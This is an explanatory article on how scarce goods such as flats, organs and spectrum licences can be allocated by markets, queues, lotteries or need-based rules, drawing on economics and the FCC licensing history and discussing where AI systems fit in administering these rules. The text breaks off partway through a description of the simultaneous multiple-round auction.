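# Which allocation mechanisms an AI administrator should use for scarce goods: markets, queues, lotteries or need-based rules

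## What are the four ways of sharing out a scarce good?

Many goods are too scarce for everyone who wants one to have one. A city may have a few hundred subsidised flats and thousands of applicants, and a hospital may have one donated kidney and several patients it would suit. Such goods are *rivalrous*, which means that one person's use takes the good away from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry contrasts a grain of rice, which Bob cannot eat without depriving Sally of it, with a Bruckner symphony, which both can enjoy.

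An *allocation mechanism* is a rule that uses facts and reports about applicants to decide who gets a scarce good. Most are markets, queues, lotteries, need-based rules or a mixture of these. Housing officers, admissions boards and transplant teams used to apply these rules, but software now does part of that work. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes how homelessness services in North America use predictive risk scores to decide whom to house first, and how public schools there use similar tools to choose which pupils get extra support. Researchers are also testing language models in this role.

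An *AI administrator* is an AI system that decides, formally or in practice, who receives a scarce good. If a caseworker signs whatever the software recommends, as is common, the software is the administrator in practice.

### What each mechanism asks of applicants

In a market, the good goes to whoever pays the price. The administrator can auction the units, or post a price and raise it until the number of buyers matches the supply. Applicants only have to pay; they don't need a doctor's letter or proof of hardship. Markets can also allocate relief from burdens. In *Taming Chance*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1987) mentions a French system of 1855 that let men buy their way out of military service by paying a tax, which the state used to attract volunteers. A bid measures *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up for the good, and that depends on wealth as well as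 need.

A queue serves people in order of arrival. People lose time standing in line, and unlike a payment, that time doesn't go to anyone else. A waiting list avoids most of that waste because people can do other things while they wait, though they still have to go without the good. Pies and Viebranz (2007), in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, note that waiting lists are more open to corruption, and to the suspicion of it, than physical lines.

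Lotteries draw names at random from a pool of eligible people. Applicants pay nothing and only have to show that they are eligible. Elster sees a lottery as the natural substitute for equal shares when dividing the good would ruin it, because it replaces equal outcomes with equal chances. The draw has to be random, and physical draws can fail to be. In the American draft lottery of 1940, which had 9,000 serial numbers, none between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, a result that chance alone would almost never produce.

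A need-based rule ranks people by their circumstances. Applicants pay no money, but they must give up some privacy to document an income, a diagnosis or a history of homelessness. Administrators often turn the answers into a *priority score*, a number computed from facts about an applicant and used to rank claims. "Need" has more than one meaning, however. Elster distinguishes giving the good to the people at the lowest level of welfare from giving it to those who would benefit most. These principles can favor different people, because a severe disability may leave someone very badly off and also limit how much a given good can do for them. The computer scientist Sanmay Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, adds a further principle that some institutions follow: choosing whoever will be best off afterwards. Some elite schools do this when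 they admit the most gifted children, regardless of how much the school improves what those children achieve.

The rules can give very different results, as an invented case shows. Four people want one flat. Each person's welfare is scored from 0 to 100, and their need is the welfare they would gain from the flat.

| Applicant | Welfare now | Welfare with the flat | Gain | Highest monthly bid | Months on the list |
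|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10 | 25 | 15 | 200 | 9 |
| Beth | 40 | 75 | 35 | 500 | 14 |
| Carla | 70 | 90 | 20 | 1,100 | 3 |
| Dev | 50 | 68 | 18 | 600 | 41 |

An auction gives the flat to Carla, and a waiting list gives it to Dev. A need-based rule gives it to Amir if it favours the worst off, or to Beth if it favours the largest gain. A lottery gives each of them a one in four chance.

Few institutions use only one of these rules. "Mixed principles is the virtually exceptionless rule," Elster wrote, as quoted by Pies and Viebranz. Israel's public housing system, as Elster described it in 1987, ranked applicants by points for dependents and present housing, then held one lottery among high scorers for the best homes and another among lower scorers for the less attractive ones. West German medical schools made each applicant's chance of admission proportional to their points. The American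 organ system of the early 1990s combined a queue with a points formula by counting time on the waiting list alongside tissue match.

The details of a mixture matter a good deal, and Moon and Guha work out the arithmetic for two common designs. In the first, the administrator ranks groups and serves them in order until the supply runs out, and everyone in the group where it runs out has an equal chance. The chance in that cutoff group is

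(units available − people in higher groups) ÷ people in the cutoff group.

If 100 flats are shared among three ranked groups of 60, 80 and 200 people, everyone in the top group gets a flat, each person in the middle group has a chance of (100 − 60) ÷ 80, or one half, and the bottom group gets none. Each newcomer to the top group lowers the chance of everyone in the middle group by 1.25 percentage points. If the supply falls to 62 flats, the middle group's chance drops from one half to 2.5 per cent, while everyone in the top group still gets a flat.

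Moon and Guha's other design gives every group a fixed share. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the original 100 flats, the group members' chances become 83, 37.5 and 10 per cent. Everyone has some chance of a flat, but ten people in the most urgent group now go without.

### The administrator's four tasks

The question "Should an AI system allocate flats?" covers four jobs. The first is choosing the mechanism, for example a points list with ties broken by lot rather than an auction. The second is setting the weights, such as how many points to give for a child or a year of waiting. The third is judging individual claims, such as whether a landlord's letter really shows that a family is about to lose its home. The last is running the procedure, which means adding up the points, drawing the lots and sending the offers.

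A system may be fit for one of these tasks and unfit for another. Ordinary software can add up points and draw lots. Judging claims is riskier. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) found that language models' rankings of homeless households changed from one run to the next, even though the same kind of model resembled lay people when it chose between two households. Setting weights involves a moral choice about whose claims count for more, and a system's ability to apply weights perfectly is no reason to let it choose them.

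*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a proposal for humanitarian aid, divides the work this way. The machine scores households and builds a queue for review, but it may never reject anyone on its own. A person sets the weights, judges the cases and can veto any of them. The EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, which it treats as high-risk. Nowak notes that a charity working through its own caseload clearly falls under that provision only if it acts for a public authority.

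However, the ban on rejection doesn't stop the machine from ranking people too low to get a flat. If there are 100 flats and the machine puts a family 300th in the queue, the family has in effect been turned down unless the reviewer reads that far. The order of the queue largely decides who gets a flat, so a human has to check the order as well as the refusals.

### Why the choice is hard

Officials can observe need only in part. Beth knows better than any official how much the flat would help her, but she has a reason to exaggerate. An administrator can instead predict need from facts that are easier to observe. This takes little work, but it misses people. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that ranked households using mobile-phone data and, in its rural evaluation, left out 53 per cent of those it was meant to reach. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) proposes using predictions to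 decide the clear cases and spending the limited budget for direct checks on people near the cutoff, where a check is most likely to change who gets the good.

People also change their behavior to benefit from the allocation rule. In a review of *Local Justice*, Elster's book on how institutions allocate scarce goods, Alvin Roth (1993) describes American transplant rules that rewarded time on the waiting list, which led doctors to list unborn fetuses so that they would build up time before birth. Most patients' health worsened as they waited, but many of the fetuses did not begin to suffer from their organ defects until they were born, so their time on the list did not reflect the same decline. Similarly, American professional basketball used to give the first pick of new players to the team that finished last, which gave teams a reason to lose. The league introduced a lottery among the weakest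 teams to reduce that incentive.

Economists call a mechanism *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose the flat goes to whoever reports the strongest desire for it on a scale of one to ten. This rule isn't strategy-proof, because everyone will write ten. If there are several flats and applicants choose in an order drawn by lot, the rule is strategy-proof, because naming anything but your favourite among the remaining flats can only hurt you. Strategy-proofness doesn't protect against lies about income or health, which concern facts rather than wants.

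An allocation is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If Amir has the north flat but wants the south one, and Beth has the south flat but wants the north one, a swap would help both, so the original allocation is not Pareto-efficient. With a single flat, giving it to any of the four applicants is Pareto-efficient, because taking it back would hurt whoever has it. The criterion therefore rules out leaving the flat empty, but it doesn't help an administrator choose between Amir and Carla.

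An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. If Amir and Beth each get the flat they like best, neither envies the other. If both prefer the north flat, whoever gets the other flat will envy the one who got it. Tossing a coin for the north flat prevents envy only before the toss, when each has a 50% chance of getting it.

These criteria can conflict even before need is considered. Suppose four people apply for two flats. Two prefer the north flat and two the south, but all would accept either. Under *random serial dictatorship*, the economists' term for choosing in a random order, each person gets their favourite with probability 5/12 and the other flat with probability 1/12. The 1/12 comes from orders in which the first two people to choose have the same favourite. Everyone would do better if the administrator tossed one coin for the north flat between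 the two who prefer it and another for the south flat between the other two. Each person would then have a 6/12 chance of their favourite and no chance of getting the other flat.

A rule called *probabilistic serial* produces that better division. All applicants draw probability from their favourite flat at the same speed until none is left, then move to their next choice, and the amount each person draws from a flat becomes their chance of getting it. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) explain in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that probabilistic serial is envy-free but not strategy-proof, since applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their favourites, while random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof but can leave applicants envying each other's chances. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that no assignment mechanism can simultaneously be strategy-proof, treat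 people with identical preferences alike and always avoid the kind of loss in the two-flat example, a result restated by Mennle and Seuken (2020) in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*.

Concern for the worst off adds another conflict. In the table of four applicants, giving the flat to Beth raises total welfare by 35 points, while giving it to Amir, the worst off, raises it by 15. A lottery treats everyone alike and raises it by 22 on average. Elster preferred a compromise, such as the largest total that still leaves everyone above a minimum, but he admitted that he could not fully justify it.

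### Local justice

Institutions have long made these compromises, and Elster's *Local Justice* (1992) was the first systematic study of how they do it. The title refers to how particular bodies, such as draft boards, universities, transplant teams and immigration authorities, decide who gets a good or bears a burden, as distinct from theories of a just society as a whole. The book classifies the principles these bodies use, including equality, waiting time, personal status and need, and traces the consequences of each. Roth observed that the material yielded no concise set of organising principles, and wished the book had paid more attention to how people adapt to the rules.

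Das argues that designers of allocating AI should nevertheless start there. Computer scientists tend to borrow their goals from economics and have the system maximise total welfare, or the welfare of the worst-off person. Real institutions often do neither. Das gives the example of organs from deceased donors, which commonly go to the sickest patients first, even where transplanting healthier patients sooner might give better results overall, because people find it harmful to live in a society that might abandon them. A system built to maximise total years of life would override that judgement even though nobody had decided to drop it. Das wants designers to settle what counts as a good outcome before they turn to predicting outcomes, optimising the allocation and examining the incentives it creates. Machine learning is most clearly useful for prediction, such as estimating whether a household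 would stay housed with a given kind of help.

There are reasons to be cautious about starting from existing practice. Some of it was indefensible. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle chose who would receive dialysis largely by judging patients' social worth. Das also cites this case as a warning. Rules that look neutral can hide prejudice too. In the 1920s Yale sought students from a wide spread of regions partly to admit fewer Jewish applicants from New York. Das also confines the argument to goods for which society has already ruled out a market, which leaves open whether society was right to do so. Das points out that Iran has a market in kidneys.

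Another weakness of local justice is that each institution may decide fairly by its own standards while the same group of people loses every time. An AI system that ran a city's housing, nursery and clinic lists together could notice this pattern more easily than separate offices with separate files. But it could also carry a single mistake about a family into all three lists.

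## When does a price get a good to those who need it most?

Supporters of prices say that an auction finds need without anyone having to prove it, because the people who want a flat most will pay most for it. Critics reply that the flat will go to whoever has the most money. Both are partly right, because the most a person will pay depends on two things:

willingness to pay = need ÷ value of a pound to that person.

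A person's need for a good is how much it would improve their life, and the value of a pound to them is how much one more pound would improve it. An extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has plenty, so a rich person may bid high even for a good they need only modestly.

Suppose four people want two identical flats. A and B are poor, and C and D are rich.

| Applicant | Need | Bid if a pound is worth 1 to everyone | Bid if a pound is worth 0.2 to the rich |
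|---|---|---|---|
| A (poor) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B (poor) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C (rich) | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| D (rich) | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If a pound is worth the same to everyone, A and B win the auction and the needs served total 16, the highest possible. If C and D are wealthier, so that a pound is worth only 0.2 to them, they outbid the others and the total falls to 8. A free lottery gives each person a one in two chance and serves 12 on average, so the wealth gap makes the auction worse than the lottery.

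### How much inequality is too much

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...*, worked out when prices are better than rationing at getting a good to those who need it most. His model covers a good that can be divided into any quantity, such as fuel. Each person buys less as the price rises, and purchases fall faster for people to whom money is worth more. The model assumes that need and income are unrelated. In the ideal allocation, everyone gets what they would buy if all incomes were equal, and Weitzman scores each method by its average squared distance from that ideal.

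An equal ration ignores differences in need, so its error is the variance of need. A price responds to need correctly but also responds to income, so its error comes from the spread in what money is worth. The difference between the two errors is

advantage of a price = variance of need − (B × p)² × variance of the value of a pound,

where p is the price at which demand matches supply and B measures how strongly demand falls as the price rises. A price does better when needs vary widely and incomes do not. Other things equal, a higher market price strengthens the case for rationing, because income then has more influence on who buys.

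Weitzman also stated the condition in terms of purchases, which an administrator can observe. A price does better than an equal ration if the variance in purchases among people with the same income is more than half the variance in the whole population. Suppose purchases across a city have a standard deviation of 5 units, which is a variance of 25, so the threshold is 12.5. A price does better if the standard deviation among households with the same income is 4 (a variance of 16), and an equal ration does better if it is 3 (a variance of 9).

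Flats and kidneys can't be divided into equal rations, so the nearest equivalent is an equal chance of getting one. Condorelli (2013) studied such goods in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*. In his model the units are identical, each person wants one, and the administrator can pursue any aim, such as saving the most lives. The administrator knows some facts about each applicant and can learn only one more, how much each would pay. Because people willing to pay a lot can pretend they aren't, no workable rule can give high bidders a worse chance than low bidders with the same known facts.

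Because of this limit, the choice of mechanism depends on whether, among applicants who look alike on file, those who would pay more are on average better recipients by the administrator's own standard.

| As willingness to pay rises, average value to the administrator... | Best rule when applicants look alike |
|---|---|
| rises | auction |
| falls | free lottery |
| falls, then rises | auction with a minimum bid, then a free lottery for any units left |
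| rises, then falls | auction with a maximum bid, with lots drawn among those who reach it |

If applicants differ in visible ways, a priority list based on those differences replaces the lottery in the second row. In the example of the two flats, the low bidders have an average need of 8 and the high bidders 4. If the administrator favoured low bids to reach the needier applicants, C and D would bid low too. No rule based only on bids can serve needs totalling more than the lottery's average of 12.

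Condorelli gives flu vaccination as a case where a price would probably allocate a good to the wrong people. Vaccinating someone is more useful if they meet many others at work. Richer people would pay more for the vaccine, but they probably have jobs with less contact, so the highest bidders would tend not to be the people whose vaccination matters most.

In the same model, an auction saves more lives than a lottery if willingness to pay rises with the number of lives a treatment would save. The fact that a hospital has aims other than money is therefore not enough reason to reject an auction. But Condorelli suggests that in medicine the hidden traits that make a treatment effective may be unrelated to willingness to pay, in which case an auction has no advantage over a lottery.

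### What happens to the money

The comparison so far covers only who gets the good, but an auction also raises money. Weitzman left this revenue out of his model and warned that how it is used might matter more than anything else.

In the unequal version of the example, the price rises to £9, where A drops out. C and D each pay £9, which lowers each one's welfare by 1.8 units because a pound is worth 0.2 to them. If none of the four benefits from the money, their total welfare is 8 − 3.6, or 4.4, far below the lottery's 12. If the four instead share the £18 equally, each receives £4.50, which adds 4.5 units each for A and B and 0.9 each for C and D. The auction's total is then 15.2, which is higher than the lottery's.

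It also leaves nobody worse off than the lottery would on average. A gets 4.5 either way, and the other three do better with the auction. If the £18 goes only to A and B, the total is 22.4, which is more than the 16 from giving them the flats for free. The auction beats the lottery here if each pound raised produces more than about 0.42 units of welfare.

*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) includes the use of revenue in its model. The goods differ in quality, and everyone agrees which are better. Each applicant has a public label, such as an income band, and a private willingness to pay. The administrator wants to help people to whom a pound is worth more, but it can't observe that value and has to estimate it from labels and bids. It also values each pound of revenue at the benefit the pound could bring in its best available use.

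Akbarpour and colleagues find two reasons for departing from market prices. One comes from the label that identifies a person's group. If a pound is worth more to the average member of a group than in any other use open to the administrator, and everyone in the group wants the good at least a little, the administrator should give away some of the lowest-quality units by lottery to the members who would pay least. This also lets it charge less for the better units, so the rest of the group benefits too. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) similarly finds that a free public option becomes worthwhile once the average value of a pound to recipients exceeds the cost of public funds.

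The other reason is that low bids may be such a strong sign of poverty that the administrator should offer some units at a reduced price and ration them by lot, even if the revenue is put to good use. In an example from Akbarpour and colleagues, two people bid $500,000 and $50,000 for the same house, and the lower bidder is probably poorer. If tax records show that they have the same income, the gap is weaker evidence of poverty, although one of them may still have worse health or job prospects. A gap between bids of $10 and $1 for a cinema ticket mostly reflects how much each person wants to see the film.

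Making every unit free is best only under stronger conditions. The money from selling one unit to the highest bidder must do no more good than giving that unit to a random applicant. In the example, the highest bid is £30 and a random applicant gains 6 on average, so a completely free lottery is best only if a pound of revenue is worth 0.2 or less. If the administrator can pay cash directly to the group it wants to help, making every unit free is never best.

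For values above 0.2, a mixture does better than the free lottery. Suppose each of the four people stands for thousands of similar applicants, so nobody's choice changes the odds for the others. The administrator offers half the flats at a fixed price of £18 and raffles the rest among everyone who declines. People like C value a flat at £30, so they will pay £18 for a certain one rather than take a one in three chance of a free one. Everyone else enters the raffle. The table gives the results for each set of four applicants.

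| Rule | Needs served | Money raised | Total welfare if the money helps none of them | Total welfare if they share it equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction at £9 | 8 | £18 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| Free lottery | 12 | £0 | 12 | 12 |
| Half sold at £18, half raffled | 12 | £18 | 8.4 | 19.2 |

The mixture raises as much as the auction and meets as much need as the lottery. But this depends on choosing the price well, because at £25 nobody would buy, and at £5 people like D would buy too.

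Despite these cases, Akbarpour and colleagues expect market prices to be best in many settings, and perhaps most. Prices work well when companies bid for public resources such as radio spectrum, because the public can usually make better use of the revenue than the bidders can. They also work well for cheap everyday goods, because differences in taste explain most differences in bids. In the model, the more an AI administrator knows about applicants' incomes, the more it can treat a bid as a sign of how much someone wants the good rather than how wealthy they are. Better data can therefore strengthen the case for prices among people with similar means, while also helping the administrator direct free units to poorer groups.

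### When the administrator doesn't control the whole market

Sometimes the sellers are the people in need. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a market in which sellers desperate for cash accept low offers, so the price is low even though each extra pound would help them a great deal. In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) studied what a regulator should do in such a market if it can't change the general distribution of wealth. If one side is poorer than the other, the best policy is to charge buyers more than sellers receive and pay the difference to the poorer side in equal lump sums. If the inequality is among the buyers or among the sellers, and their behaviour in the market reveals it, a controlled price with rationing may be best.

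These designs require the regulator to know how need and the value of money vary across the population, which can't be learned from bids alone. D's bid of £10 could come from a rich person with a need of 2 or from a poor person with a need of 10. *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution* shows that data on demand can't separate these explanations unless the quality of the good varies for reasons unrelated to the buyers. Without such variation, an AI system trained only on past sales couldn't tell whether wealth or need explained the bids, and the administrator would need outside evidence, such as surveys or income records.

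A free option can also change what private sellers charge. Mekonnen (2026), in *Luck Out or Outpay?*, gives an example with one private seller and no production costs. A quarter of buyers value the good at 1, half at 4 and a quarter at 11. The seller initially charges 4 and serves everyone except the lowest group. The government then raffles off enough free units for a quarter of the population. The middle buyers gained nothing from buying at 4, so they now prefer to enter the raffle. The seller could cut its price to keep some of them, but it earns more by raising the price to about 7.33 and serving only the top group, who will pay that much rather than accept a one-in-three chance of winning a free unit.

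The lowest group gains because it now has some chance of getting the good. But buyers' average gain falls from 1.75 to about 1.67 because the top group pays much more. The effect shrinks as more private firms compete and disappears when there are very many. An administrator that raffles public flats in a city with one dominant landlord should therefore watch private rents as well as its own list.

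### Equal budgets of artificial money

If unequal wealth distorts bids, an administrator can give everyone the same budget in a currency that buys only the scarce goods. In a scheme that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979, applicants use this artificial money to buy chances of getting each good, and the administrator adjusts the prices until the chances sold for each unit add up to one.

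Suppose there are three flats, one large, one medium and one small, and Eve, Finn and Gita will each get one. They all rank the flats in that order, but Eve and Finn value them at 10, 2 and 0, while Gita values them at 10, 8 and 0. A plain lottery gives each person a one in three chance of each flat, which is worth 4 each to Eve and Finn and 6 to Gita.

Suppose each of them now gets 100 tokens. A guaranteed claim to the large flat costs 200 tokens, the medium flat costs 100 and the small one is free. Eve and Finn each buy a 50% chance of the large flat and take the small one if they lose. Gita buys the medium flat. Eve and Finn now each have an expected value of 5 and Gita gets 8, so all three gain. A system that collected only rankings would have received three identical lists and couldn't have found this improvement.

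The resulting chances are Pareto-efficient, and nobody prefers another person's chances, because anyone could have bought them with the same budget. People can still envy what others receive after the draw, as with a coin toss. To limit this envy when each person can receive several goods, Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, propose giving people random token budgets. When the budgets come from a narrow range, removing one item from the envied person's share would eliminate any remaining envy. The drawback is that the final allocation may slightly exceed the supply.

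Tokens remove the effect of wealth, but bidders no longer give up other things they could buy with money, and that sacrifice helped show how much they needed the good. In the example of A, B, C and D, there is only one kind of flat and the tokens have no other use, so all four would bid their whole budget of 100 tokens, however much they needed a flat. Each would have a one in two chance of getting one, as in the free lottery.

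*Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski 2026) shows that this limit is general. If applicants don't pay real money and the administrator has no other information about them, no mechanism can tell apart two people with the same relative preferences, even if one needs everything on offer ten times as much. It can reveal only how strongly each person prefers one good to another. Equal budgets therefore work best when people with greater need are also pickier. If those with greater need are more flexible, the administrator can sometimes do better by rewarding flexibility.

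For example, suppose a city has one flat in the north and one in the south. One applicant can use only the north flat and another only the south flat, and each has a need of 6. Two others would take either flat, and each has a need of 10. With equal budgets, everyone has a one-in-two chance of getting a flat they can use, and the expected total need met is 16.

The administrator could instead offer a choice between a 40 per cent chance of a named flat and a 60 per cent chance of a flat that is equally likely to be in the north or the south. The picky applicants choose the named flat, because the other option gives them only a 30 per cent chance of the one they can use. The flexible applicants choose the 60 per cent chance. The expected total rises to 16.8. If the picky applicants had needs of 10 and the flexible ones needs of 6, the same choice would lower the total from 16 to 15.2.

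Which case applies is a question of fact. Tokarski cites a 2023 study by Cook and colleagues that found lower-income households were less selective when applying for affordable housing. A city with applicants like these could offer a faster list for people who agree to take any suitable home. That list might reach people in precarious informal housing who can't document their situation. School places may work the other way, since a family that insists on a bilingual programme may have a child who would benefit from it more than most. Rewarding flexibility also has a drawback, because some people who accept any flat will get the one they like less and would gladly swap.

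Feeding America, a network of more than 200 food banks, already uses artificial money. Its Choice System, which the economist Canice Prendergast has described, lets food banks bid for donated food. A food bank with plenty of fresh vegetables can save its currency for pasta or tinned goods. Food banks that serve more people receive more currency.

Tokarski points out that this formula misses differences in local donations. If banks with few local donors are also less particular about what they receive, the system could sell mixed loads at a discount, and those banks would get more food for the same budget. If they are more particular, bidding item by item is probably better. Unequal budgets are also a blunt way to help different groups, because a larger budget lets a bank buy more of everything at the same prices, while a bank in a farming region may specifically lack food that keeps. Tokarski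 proves that an administrator can usually do better by changing the mix of goods it offers each group, such as by setting aside some tinned food for rural banks.

A token market can be Pareto-efficient without producing much welfare. In *Who Cares More?*, Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021) studied goods that everyone ranks alike, such as earlier and later appointments. They found that a market in which everyone starts with an equal share can fall well short of the best rule available even to an administrator who can't observe how urgent each case is. That rule sometimes leaves appointments unused, because giving impatient people a small risk of no appointment, instead of a late one, discourages patient people from choosing the option meant for the impatient.

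Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, estimated how much equal budgets would achieve in practice. They used high-school choices in Seattle to estimate how strongly 898 students preferred each of 11 schools. Their baseline was probabilistic serial, the rule from the previous section, which uses only students' rankings. They compared it with four rules that also use the strength of preferences and maximise the same measure of welfare, each under stricter limits than the last.

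The least restricted rule, which respects only the number of places at each school, raised average welfare by 0.053. That is equivalent to moving about 48 of the 898 students from their worst school to their favourite. When the rule also had to ensure that no student preferred another's chances, 79 per cent of the gain remained, or about 0.042. The artificial-money market gained only 0.002, equivalent to moving about two students.

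Avoiding envy therefore explains only a small part of the loss. Most of it comes from also requiring that everyone face the same prices with the same budget. The 0.002 figure comes from the best market outcomes that Eraslan and colleagues could find, so better ones may exist. The envy-free rule is also easier to compute, and it gives students in large systems stronger reasons to report their preferences honestly. A token market can lose that incentive if the administrator picks the market-clearing prices that give the highest welfare. For school places like Seattle's, an administrator that can collect reliable information on how strong preferences are would do better to optimise directly under a no-envy rule than to run a token market.

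### Goods that perhaps should not be for sale

Some critics object to selling certain goods even where a price would get them to those who need them most. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods call for different principles, so that medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified. If money can buy both, he argued, success in one area of life dominates all the others. Michael Sandel worries in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that poor people may have little real choice about what they sell or go without. He has a separate worry that pricing something can change how people value it, as when payment turns a civic duty into a service for hire.

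Debra Satz's *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) judges each market by whether the people trading are desperate or badly informed, and whether the trade seriously harms them or undermines people's standing as equals. Alvin Roth, a market designer, argued in 2007 that the repugnance many people feel toward some trades, even when both parties consent, limits which markets can exist. The best-known example is the ban on buying kidneys in most countries.

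Equal tokens remove much of the worry about wealth, since nobody can bring in outside money. Sharing the revenue removes some of it. Neither fully resolves the concern that a price changes what a good means, although bids between food banks seem far removed from selling food to hungry people. What people find repugnant also varies between societies and over time. Many societies once condemned lending at interest, and many people today would be shocked by the old French tax for avoiding military service. A designer may have to respect such feelings without treating them as proof that a trade is wrong.

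Bans on sale can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Suppose A wins a flat in the free lottery and C, who values it at £30, offers £20 for it. The flat is worth 9 to A and each pound is worth 1, so selling would leave A better off by 11. C would gain too, but the flat would go from A, whose need is 9, to C, whose need is 6. In Condorelli's model, resale must be banned whenever a lottery is the best rule, because otherwise the highest bidders would end up with the flats.

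Weitzman accepted that letting people sell their rations makes both buyer and seller better off, but he thought that societies sometimes care about who receives certain goods, regardless of overall welfare. He called these "natural right goods" and gave food, shelter, legal aid and medical care as examples, while admitting that any list is somewhat arbitrary. A should keep the flat if housing belongs on the list, but should be free to sell it if the aim is to make A's life go as well as possible.

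## What happened when the same good was given out by lottery and by auction?

Two phone networks or broadcasters that use the same radio frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so governments usually license only one company to use it there. Since the early 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has awarded mobile phone licences by hearing, by lottery and by auction. Applicants behaved very differently under each rule, although this wasn't a controlled experiment, because technology and demand changed over the same years.

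### Hearings and lotteries

From 1927, American law required regulators to license whoever would best serve the public interest. If several applicants wanted the same licence, the FCC held a comparative hearing, where each applicant argued its case and outsiders could object. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, reports complaints that these hearings took months or years and were often decided by trivial differences or political favour.

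Applications for cellular phone licences overwhelmed the system. The FCC offered two licences in each city, one for a local telephone company and one for a newcomer. Gregson counts nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest markets and more than 550 for the markets ranked 61 to 90 in *Cellular licenses*, a trade-press history. One company sent 240 cartons of binders. A case could cost an applicant several hundred thousand dollars, and in some markets a single transmitter site decided who won. The telephone companies had few rivals for their licences and usually settled among themselves, so most of them began service before the newcomers.

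In 1984 the FCC switched to lotteries for licences in markets outside the largest 30. It drew a name, reviewed the winner, let others petition against the award and drew again if it refused the licence. Commissioner Quello objected in *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello Dissenting in Part* (1984) that the applicants differed in important ways that would not affect a draw.

Entering a lottery took far less work than going through a hearing, and businesses known as application mills copied the same form for thousands of customers. The first round in which applicants knew they were entering a lottery drew more than 5,100 applications, and the last round for metropolitan areas, in 1986, drew more than 37,000. Bazelon and colleagues put the total for cellular licences at nearly 400,000. Gregson's list of winners includes a plumber, an accountant and a welder who had no intention of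 building a phone network. They could sell their licences to companies that intended to build one, and some winners made tens of millions of dollars.

So many people applied because winners could resell their licences. Suppose a licence will resell for $10 million and an application costs $500. Applying is worthwhile on average until there are 20,000 applicants, who together will have spent $10 million, the full value of the licence. A free lottery for a good that winners can resell may therefore waste as much as the contest it replaced.

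Lotteries were faster than hearings, but by less than their supporters had hoped. The averages in the table come from a 1997 FCC report to Congress, as summarised in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The averages cover different kinds of licence, so the allocation method explains only part of the difference in speed.

| Method | How the FCC chose | Number of applicants | Average days from application to award | Who received the licence's value |
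|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Strongest case on paper | Nearly 200 for the 30 largest cellular markets | 720 | The winner |
| Lottery | Random draw, then a review | Nearly 400,000 for cellular licences | 412 | The winner |
| Auction | Highest bid | Over 1,800 qualified bidders in the first 14 sales | 233 | Largely the public |

Some cases took far longer than the average. Five applicants entered the lottery for one of the licences in Portland, Maine, and the FCC had still not made a final award ten years after they applied.

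### Why resale was a poor repair

The economist Ronald Coase had argued for selling spectrum in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. Officials said they had to choose who could use it because frequencies were scarce and signals interfered. Coase replied that land is scarce too, yet the government doesn't hold hearings to decide who may farm it. He saw interference as a reason to define each user's rights clearly, just as property boundaries define a landowner's. The government could then sell those rights, and each buyer would have to weigh its own use against what others would pay.

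Coase also argued that if rights are clear and trading costs nothing, a licence will end up with whoever can earn the most from it, regardless of who gets it first. Under those conditions the lottery might be harmless, since any plumber who won could sell to a phone company. In practice, trading has costs. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001), written by two FCC staff members, points to slow bargaining and to owners who hold out for more money, especially when a buyer needs licences from many different owners.

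Suppose a phone company would earn 100 from a network covering the north and south of a region, but only 30 from either half alone. Two lottery winners each own the licence for one half. If the company buys the northern licence for 45, the southern one is worth 70 to it, so its owner can demand almost that much. The company could pay almost 115 for a network worth 100. If it foresees this, it may never buy the first licence.

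Resale could also take many years. *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services* (Kwerel, 2000) lists 38 first sales of licences in the 30 largest markets, where the FCC had given licences away through hearings and settlements. Twenty of those sales took place in 1995, more than a decade after cellular service began. Companies also merge for other reasons, so a late sale doesn't prove that the first owner was the wrong one. Even when resale quickly moved a licence to a better user, the first owner kept money that the public could have had.

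### Selling many licences at once

In 1993 Congress gave the FCC the power to auction licences. The simplest design would have been to sell them one after another, but that would have created a new problem for the phone company in the example. Suppose one local firm values the north at 45 and another values the south at 45. The phone company values the licences most, since it would earn 100 from the pair. But it must pay about 45 for the north, which is worth only 30 on its own, before it knows what the south will cost.

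If the south also sells for about 45, the company gains 10. But if the southern firm values its licence at 75, the company will stop at 70 and be left with only the northern licence, which cost 15 more than it is worth alone. A cautious company may therefore stop bidding for the north at 30. If both local firms value their licences at 45, they will then win and earn 90 between them, 10 less than the phone company would have earned with both.

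The FCC instead chose a new design called the *simultaneous multiple-round auction*, which economists including Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had developed.

1. Each bidder pays a deposit, which limits how much spectrum it can bid for.
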